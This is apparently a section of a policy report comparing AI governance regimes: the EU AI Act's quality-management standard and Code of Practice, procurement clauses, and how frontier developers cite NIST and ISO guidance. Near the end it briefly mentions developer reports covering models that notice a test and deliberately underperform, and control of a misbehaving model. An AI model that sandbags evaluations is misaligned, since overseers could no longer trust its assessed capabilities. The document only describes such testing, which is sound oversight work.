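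This is much stronger than anything in the American laws, so the standard's contents matter a great deal. Article 17 of the act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. The European committee for AI standards, CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, has drafted its own standard for this, prEN 18286, even though ISO/IEC 42001 looks like an obvious candidate and already has a European edition. The draft went out for public comment in October 2025.

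The reason is that the two documents have different purposes. ISO/IEC 42001 serves the organisation's own objectives. The quality system in Article 17 is meant to ensure that each product meets the act's requirements, which protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights. It must include a legal compliance strategy, monitoring of products after sale, and procedures for reporting serious incidents to authorities. A company could accept a risk that the act does not allow and still conform to ISO/IEC 42001. If conforming to the standard created a presumption of compliance with the act, companies would partly be setting their own legal limits.

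I think the committee was right, but a company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate will have to check its system against a second standard, and writing new standards takes time. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, partly because the standards were not ready.

Article 17 applies to high-risk systems, so the new standard would matter to a company that built a hospital triage tool on Model M. It doesn't directly help Model M's developer, which has to rely on the Code of Practice.

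### The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models

Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice for the Commission, which published it on 10 July 2025. Developers that sign it can use it to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models until a harmonised standard is available. Following the code does not create a presumption of conformity, and the code states that it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Developers that don't sign must show compliance by other adequate means. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

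One of the Code's two main documents on models is the **Model Documentation Form**, in its transparency chapter. The form covers a model's properties, distribution, intended uses, training process, data, computing power and energy use. Each item is marked for the EU's AI Office, national authorities, or companies that build on the model. Authorities get their items on request. Signatories keep the documentation for ten years, and the Code encourages them to consider publishing it but doesn't require them to. For Model M, the form would be similar to the first five fields of NIST's template, but with an audience already assigned to each item.

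The **Safety and Security Model Report** is for models with systemic risk, which the act presumes above 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer sends it to the AI Office, generally without redactions, by the time it releases the model in the EU. It has to justify why the remaining risk is acceptable, including the safety margin, and describe the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. Part of Model M's report might read:

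> The developer accepts the biology risk because specialists who attacked the classifier for several weeks obtained only fragments of dangerous instructions. That reasoning would fail if anyone found a reliable way past the classifier. The developer has not measured uplift, and explains below why it considers the red-team result sufficient.

The Code asks for state-of-the-art evaluations and gives uplift studies as one possible method. The AI Office could therefore reasonably ask why the developer had not done one, and the developer might struggle to explain.

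This is close to the release argument in NIST's misuse guidelines, except that a regulator reads it. The public may see much less, because signatories publish a summary only if, and to the extent that, it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. A European regulator could therefore read the full case for releasing Model M, while the public would rely on the summary that California requires.

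### Purchase conditions

Buyers can require documents without legislation. In December 2025 the US Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-26-04, which tells federal agencies buying large language models to ask vendors for documents such as an acceptable use policy and a model, system or data card. A system card would therefore help Model M's developer sell to the government, though one with little detail might be enough.

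A private buyer can name a standard and be more precise:

> The supplier shall hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate whose scope includes the training of Model M. It shall give the buyer its statement of applicability and notify the buyer within five days if the certifier suspends the certificate.

The words about scope matter most, because they stop the supplier from offering a certificate for some other product.

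### Is naming a standard enough?

| Law or code | What Model M's developer would say about standards | Would naming one be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Version A or Version B | Possibly |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Something like Version B, with more detail | Probably not |
| Texas act | Nothing, unless it needs the defence | No, it must show substantial compliance |
| Colorado's 2026 law | Nothing about a risk framework | Naming one brings no defence |
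| FRONTIER Act, if passed | Whatever the Commerce Department's rules require | Depends on the rules |
| EU harmonised standard | That the model conforms, once a suitable standard exists | No, it must conform |
| EU Code of Practice | How it meets each commitment | No |

Critics of the duty to describe want governments to write the standards and enforce them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that federal agencies should be able to start formal standard-setting and hold companies to the resulting standards, including minimum safety measures. This would remove the advantage of Version A, but it would achieve little if the standard required little. For example, a company could satisfy a law requiring conformity to NIST's draft base template with one line identifying Model M. The case for waiting is stronger for tests of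 dangerous capabilities, which change quickly, than for rules requiring companies to date their records or explain omissions.

Audits are another way to hold developers to vague promises. California's legislators removed a requirement for independent audits from SB 53 after opposition, according to the California Assembly Privacy Committee. Illinois has since adopted one. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reports that on 6 July 2026 the state's governor signed a law modelled on California's and New York's, and *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (Edinger, 2026) describes the law's annual third-party audits of safety practices. The FRONTIER Act would also require a yearly audit of whether a large developer complies with its own framework. An auditor could check Version B against the developer's records but would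 have almost nothing to check in Version A, so audits work best where the law also demands detail.

Congress could still change much of this. A Senate draft described by Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, would create a duty of care for AI companies and override state AI laws, possibly including the clauses in California and New York. A narrower bill, H.R. 6461, passed committee in June 2026 and would set up a NIST pilot for model documentation templates. The bill would give NIST's template work its own statute, but *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation*, from the House Science Committee Republicans, describes the resulting resources as voluntary, so Model M's developer could still ignore them.

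## How far developers cite and follow the guidance

Frontier developers mostly build their safety documents around their own frameworks. When they mention guidance from NIST, ISO or industry bodies, they usually describe it as an influence without specifying which parts they use. Several still do much of what the guidance recommends, and at least one did so before the guidance existed, so counting citations is a poor way to measure practice.

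### Four degrees of use

A developer can claim to use a document in four ways, and outsiders can check some of these claims much more easily than others.

| Degree | What Model M's developer might write | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Naming | "Relevant standards include ISO/IEC 42001." | Almost nothing |
| Informing | "NIST's misuse guidelines informed our biology tests." | Very little, since any resemblance would make it true |
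| Mapping | "Practice 5.3: see the release argument in our system card. Practice 6.5: not adopted, because we pay a standing team instead." | Every entry that points to a public record |
| Certification or assessment | "An accredited auditor found that our API service conforms to ISO/IEC 42001." | The auditor's finding and its scope |

The degrees describe how much evidence a developer offers, and a higher degree does not always mean better practice. A developer that maps its work to NIST's 20 misuse practices and admits to skipping eight tells readers more than a developer whose certificate covers only a small division. Phrases such as "aligned with" and "consistent with" belong to the second degree unless the developer also lists the practices they refer to.

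Outsiders can also assess a developer that cites no guidance. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management standards in AI and in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. A company could score well without knowing about those standards.

### What developers give as their basis

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* contains one of the clearest references to outside standards. The company wrote it as both its safety framework under California's SB 53 and the public summary that the EU's Code of Practice asks for. It describes OpenAI's approach as "informed by emerging national and international AI risk management standards", including ISO 42001 and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. It also credits METR, the evaluator that first proposed responsible scaling policies, and unnamed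 industry best practices.

This falls between the two versions of Model M's entry in the previous section. OpenAI names two documents, which is better than referring only to "relevant standards", but the sentence does not identify any clause that changed what the company does.

An earlier OpenAI statement is vaguer. The G7's Hiroshima Process invites companies to report on their risk management, and the OECD publishes the reports. In its report, on the site of the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI called its general risk management principles "aligned with ISO 27001 and NIST". NIST has many publications, so a reader can't tell which OpenAI meant.

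Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) refers to the guidance even more loosely, describing itself as "informed by the broader conversation" on such frameworks.

Anthropic published its SB 53 framework on 19 December 2025, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that it was the first major AI company to do so. Anthropic's announcement describes the risks covered, the capability tiers and the protection of model weights, but mentions none of the four bodies that write the guidance. The law requires the framework itself to address standards.

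The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) compared the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with international risk management standards. It found that the companies often left the relation between their frameworks and the standards implicit. Microsoft is more explicit in its yearly report on responsible AI, which it has arranged under the four functions of NIST's framework (govern, map, measure and manage), though this is a coarse form of mapping.

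System cards depend even more on in-house frameworks. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, has a "Preparedness Assessment", named after the company's Preparedness Framework. It sorts biological capabilities into High and Critical, whereas the Frontier Governance Framework uses tiers numbered 1 to 3. Readers have to match the two scales before they can compare the card with the legal document.

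In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the company tested for severe risks as outlined in its own Responsible Scaling Policy and its SB 53 framework. The card for version 5.2, released two months later, has the same kind of structure. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, goes through it section by section, starting with the evaluations under the scaling policy. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) likewise assesses dangerous capabilities "in accordance with" xAI's own framework. In Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), the chapter on frontier safety starts with an assessment under Google's framework. (That report covers one Gemini 4 model. Google has since released another, Gemini 4 Carbon, which Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon*, calls its strongest.)

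Some companies have no public safety framework in which to cite guidance. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) found none for three of the companies it assessed. Guidance on reporting tests also applies only if a developer runs them, and a few months earlier the institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) had found no biology or chemistry tests for R1, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

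The table below shows the basis each developer gives for its safety work. "In-house" means the developer ties its tests to its own framework, though the developer may still mention NIST or ISO elsewhere in the same document.

| Developer | Document and date | Stated basis | Degree of use of outside guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework, 28 May 2026 | ISO/IEC 42001, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Informing |
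| OpenAI | Hiroshima Process report | ISO 27001 and "NIST" | Informing |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 system card, 17 November 2026 | Preparedness Framework | In-house |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 system card, 1 September 2026 | Responsible Scaling Policy and SB 53 framework | In-house |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 system card, November 2026 | Responsible Scaling Policy | In-house |
| Anthropic | Page on voluntary commitments | ISO/IEC 42001 | Certification |
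| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, 17 April 2026 | "Broader conversation" on safety frameworks | Informing |
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon report, October 2026 | Frontier Safety Framework | In-house |
| xAI | Grok 4.20 system card, 7 April 2026 | Own AI framework | In-house |
| Meta | Safety framework, 2025 version | Own framework | Often implicit, across the five companies compared |
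| Microsoft | Safety framework, 2025 version | Own framework | Often implicit, across the five companies compared |
| Microsoft | Yearly responsible AI report | NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Coarse mapping |
| Amazon | Certificate, November 2024 | ISO/IEC 42001 | Certification |
| IBM | Certificate, 2025 | ISO/IEC 42001 | Certification |
| DeepSeek | Tests of R1, as of July 2025 | No biology or chemistry tests found | None |

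The detailed mappings come from people outside the developers. The Secure Controls Framework matched NIST's profile to its own controls, and the Oxford researchers compared company frameworks with ISO's standards. A developer could do this much more accurately because it knows what its staff did.

### ISO/IEC 42001 certificates

A buyer who wants assurance about a foundation model should check whether the certificate's scope includes training.

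| Holder | What the certificate covers | Model development? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its "AI management system" | The description doesn't settle it |
| Amazon Web Services | Four cloud services when announced: Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe | No, it names products |
| Microsoft | Products including Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot | No, it names products |
| IBM | The management system behind its Granite open models | Yes, at least for Granite |

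This list is not complete, because companies announce certificates on sales and compliance pages and can add services later.

Amazon's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers Bedrock, a service through which customers use models from several companies, including Anthropic. An auditor examining Bedrock could check how Amazon selects, hosts and monitors those models, but would learn little about how their developers trained them. The scope matters because a buyer who saw "ISO/IEC 42001" next to the name of a model on Bedrock could easily think the auditor had also examined the model's training.

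Anthropic's wording is harder to interpret. The standard uses "AI management system" for whatever an adopter certifies, so the phrase could describe a certificate for the whole company or for the API alone. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Becomes One of the First Frontier AI Labs to Achieve ISO* refers readers to the company's Trust Center for details and quotes an Anthropic spokesperson's hope that the certificate gives partners and the public further assurance about AI safety. The certificate could do that for a biology risk only if the audited system included the tests and the release decision.

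A developer certified under ISO/IEC 42001 can also have large gaps in its safety policy. The Future of Life Institute noted in November 2025 that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy specified no measures for finding new kinds of danger before a frontier model's release, though it added that the company's red teaming and bug bounties could help. An auditor would have no reason to object, because the standard does not specify how a developer should look for new kinds of danger.

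### Partnership on AI's assessment of 13 developers

The best published evidence on whether developers follow a body's guidance comes from the body itself. On 29 April 2026, Partnership on AI released its second progress report on how developers document the effects of their models after release, according to its *Resource Library*. Pratt and Tanjaya wrote both reports.

They assessed the Allen Institute for AI, Alibaba, Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Stability AI. xAI is a notable absence. They reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports. Smith (2026), in *Report on foundation model impacts released*, explains that they split the four practices from their earlier report into 19 processes, which are activities that help a company adopt a practice. They then rated progress separately for "practice leaders" and for the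 rest of the field:

| Practice | Leaders | Rest of the field |
|---|---|---|
| Share usage information | Significant | Limited or moderate |
| Enable and share research on effects on society | Moderate | Moderate |
| Report incidents and disclose policy violations | Moderate | Limited |
| Share user feedback | Moderate | Moderate |

The first row has two ratings for the rest of the field because the two tables in Partnership on AI's summary differ. "Limited" better fits the summary's main finding that most developers often lag behind a few leaders in sharing information.

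Reporting on usage has improved most. In November 2024, few or none of the developers shared usage information, and by 2026 the leaders had made significant progress. PAI concludes that companies that host their own models can track how and why people use them without compromising privacy. Privacy is therefore not a good reason for Model M's developer to withhold usage figures, which it could publish by sector and country.

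Progress on reporting incidents was slower, though it matters more for safety. Partnership on AI found that developers report sexual images of children that people upload or generate, but that outsiders don't know how common other misuse is. American law requires online services to report such images to a national clearing house once they know of them. Those reports therefore have an agreed definition and a place to be sent, while attempts to get weapons advice have neither.

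Companies collect feedback on security flaws more readily than on wider safety concerns. They report some security incidents voluntarily but often overlook harm to users. Software companies have exchanged information about flaws for decades, and they probably found it easy to extend the habit to AI.

Developers have pointed to risks to entry-level workers, but have not published research on the treatment of the workers who label their data. They report environmental effects in different ways, which makes comparison difficult. For open models, PAI found that the scientific and policy guidance is hard to put into practice and that this reduces reporting. This is an unusual finding from a body that writes guidance, and it suggests that some developers who ignore advice on open models do so for reasons other than secrecy.

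The assessment has some important limits:

- Pratt and Tanjaya acknowledged in their first report that the processes "do not fully operationalize a practice". A company could carry out most of them and still tell the public little.
- The ratings are for groups. A reader of the summary can't look up Mistral or Alibaba, and a company in the slower group can assume that the criticism applies to someone else.
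- The researchers used public sources, so they could not credit a company for what it tells regulators or competitors in private. PAI itself observes that new laws and commitments increasingly favour disclosure behind closed doors.
- Progress is not the same as a good result. A developer that went from publishing nothing to publishing one vague page has made progress.

The assessment mainly covers what happens after release, so it can't show whether developers follow PAI's advice on the pre-systems card or on publishing every pre-release test.

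*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a broader measure, gave an average score of about 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. Part of the fall may be due to changes in the index, which added new indicators and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Scores ranged from 14 for xAI to 95 for IBM, whose models are not among the most capable and so carry less of the risk that the misuse guidance addresses.

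### Doing what the guidance asks without citing it

Anthropic measured uplift in biology at least 16 months before NIST released its draft on measuring uplift in November 2026, so it could not have cited the draft. In its July 2025 review, the Future of Life Institute credited Anthropic's report on Claude 4 Opus with more than ten evaluations in biology and chemistry, with results for humans and other models for comparison. They included red teaming by outside experts and a trial of how much the model helped people trying to acquire a biological weapon, a kind of study that Model M's developer skipped.

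OpenAI's governance framework also closely matches NIST's misuse guidelines in places. The company commits to documenting why a model's remaining risk is acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would fail. The first part is almost exactly the record in NIST's Practice 5.3, though OpenAI does not mention NIST in that passage. The second part follows the EU's Code of Practice.

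OpenAI goes further than the guidance in two respects. The first is its baseline for biological risk. A model reaches the second of OpenAI's three tiers if it gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. This baseline is fixed at a date before the first widely used chatbots, so it doesn't move as rivals release more capable models. NIST's guidelines instead compare a new model with existing ones.

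The second is how it treats doubtful results. OpenAI reports that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. The Frontier Model Forum's tiers don't cover this case. Under OpenAI's rule, Model M's developer would have to treat the model as able to help a novice until an uplift study showed otherwise.

Readers of the framework can't confirm that OpenAI kept these commitments for a particular model. OpenAI promises to document its justification for a release, which is different from publishing it. The uplift trial is better evidence, because Anthropic ran it and described the result.

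Developers also follow some guidance, such as NIST's Practice 5.2 on weighing the misuse risk of each deployment, just by selling their products sensibly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of one underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations that do defensive or medical work can apply for Mythos. Anthropic gives misuse as the reason for the difference.

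### Citing the guidance and falling short of it

Since OpenAI names ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's framework as influences, its governance framework is a fair test of how much such a claim can mean. Comparing the texts item by item, as OpenAI could have done itself, gives a mixed result:

| Item in the cited document | What OpenAI has in its framework | Match |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001, clause 6.1.1: criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks | Risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for harmful manipulation | Partial |
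| ISO/IEC 42001, clause 6.1.4: effects on individuals and society | Four kinds of severe harm | Partial |
| ISO/IEC 42001, control A.8.4: a plan for telling users about incidents | A response plan, reports to authorities, and other outreach where advisable | Partial |
| NIST framework, Measure 1.1: risks that nobody can measure | Reasons why pre-release tests are a poor way to assess manipulation | Yes |
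| NIST framework, Measure 2.6: remaining risk within tolerance | No deployment while the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels | Yes, as a commitment |

The first row shows the clearest shortfall. OpenAI lists harmful manipulation, such as using a model to interfere in an election, as one of four systemic risks, but it describes its approach as exploratory and sets out no tiers. A reader therefore can't tell how much manipulation OpenAI would consider unacceptable. Setting that limit is one of the first things ISO/IEC 42001 requires of an adopter.

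OpenAI reasonably argues that monitoring after release deals with manipulation better than testing before release. But a developer can also set a limit based on what it finds through monitoring. For example, it could commit to suspending a feature if it discovers more than a certain number of covert influence campaigns in a month.

The second row reflects the document's purpose more than a failure. SB 53 and the EU Code are about catastrophes, so biased answers and lost jobs fall outside this framework, and OpenAI may assess them elsewhere. The mention of ISO/IEC 42001 could still mislead a reader who knows that the standard covers all of an adopter's effects on people.

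None of this makes OpenAI's statement false. The weakness of the second degree is that a company can be "informed by" a standard and still depart from every clause of it.

The company is more precise about security, describing its information security programme as aligned with four ISO standards and supported by SOC 2 Type II evaluations, in which outside auditors check whether controls work over a period of months. Security has had settled standards and a large audit industry for much longer, and business customers routinely ask for the documentation.

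### Why citation is uneven

NIST's misuse guidelines, its template for public documentation and its advice on measuring uplift are all still drafts. A lawyer would hesitate to promise that a company follows a text that might change or be withdrawn. A developer can still cite a draft by giving its date, however, and draft status does not explain why so few companies map their work to ISO/IEC 42001 or the Generative AI Profile, which are both final.

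Anthropic has had its Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023, and Google DeepMind published its first safety framework on 17 May 2024, before NIST released its profile or the first draft of its misuse guidelines in July 2024. By then, staff at both companies had built tests, committees and release procedures around their own frameworks and had no need to describe them in NIST's terms.

Timing better explains why the habit began than why it continues. Google has revised its framework three times since then, most recently in April 2026, and could have added a table of references each time, but it may have seen little to gain. Samadi (2026), in *From Risk Framework to Public Claim*, finds that these frameworks now share a pattern in which a concern about a capability leads to thresholds, evaluations, safeguards, internal review and selective disclosure. The Forum's guidance describes much the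 same pattern because its members' staff helped write it, so Google or OpenAI would partly be citing themselves if they cited the Forum.

Under SB 53, every precise promise in a developer's framework adds some legal risk. Anthropic and OpenAI have both responded by keeping two sets of documents. Anthropic uses one framework to comply with SB 53 and other rules, and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of what it considers best practice. OpenAI (2026) likewise describes its Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, and its Frontier Governance Framework as an application of parts of it to specific legal duties.

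The division lets a company set ambitious goals without making each one a legal duty, but the document with legal force can then be the less demanding one. Anthropic argues that transparency rules should be "flexible, lightweight requirements" that adapt as best practice develops. This is sensible while the science is young, but it also benefits Anthropic, which would have to meet the requirements.

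The claim that caution explains the wording is an inference, and some evidence points the other way. OpenAI named ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's framework in the document it wrote for regulators. SB 53 apparently prompted the citation, and the law's penalties may help explain why the citation is only one sentence long.

Companies get certificates where buyers ask for them, mostly in cloud services. A hospital or bank choosing a supplier may ask on a form about ISO/IEC 42001 certification, and a certificate for the API meets that request. Hardly any buyers ask about NIST's Practice 5.3.

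Developers now test for things that the guidance barely mentions. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon has headings for controlling a misbehaving model and for models that notice a test and deliberately underperform. OpenAI's card has chapters on AI self-improvement and on using the model inside the company before release. NIST's profile has no risk category for these topics.

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are an even more awkward case, because a document that strictly followed NIST's model-only template could contain the same entries for both.
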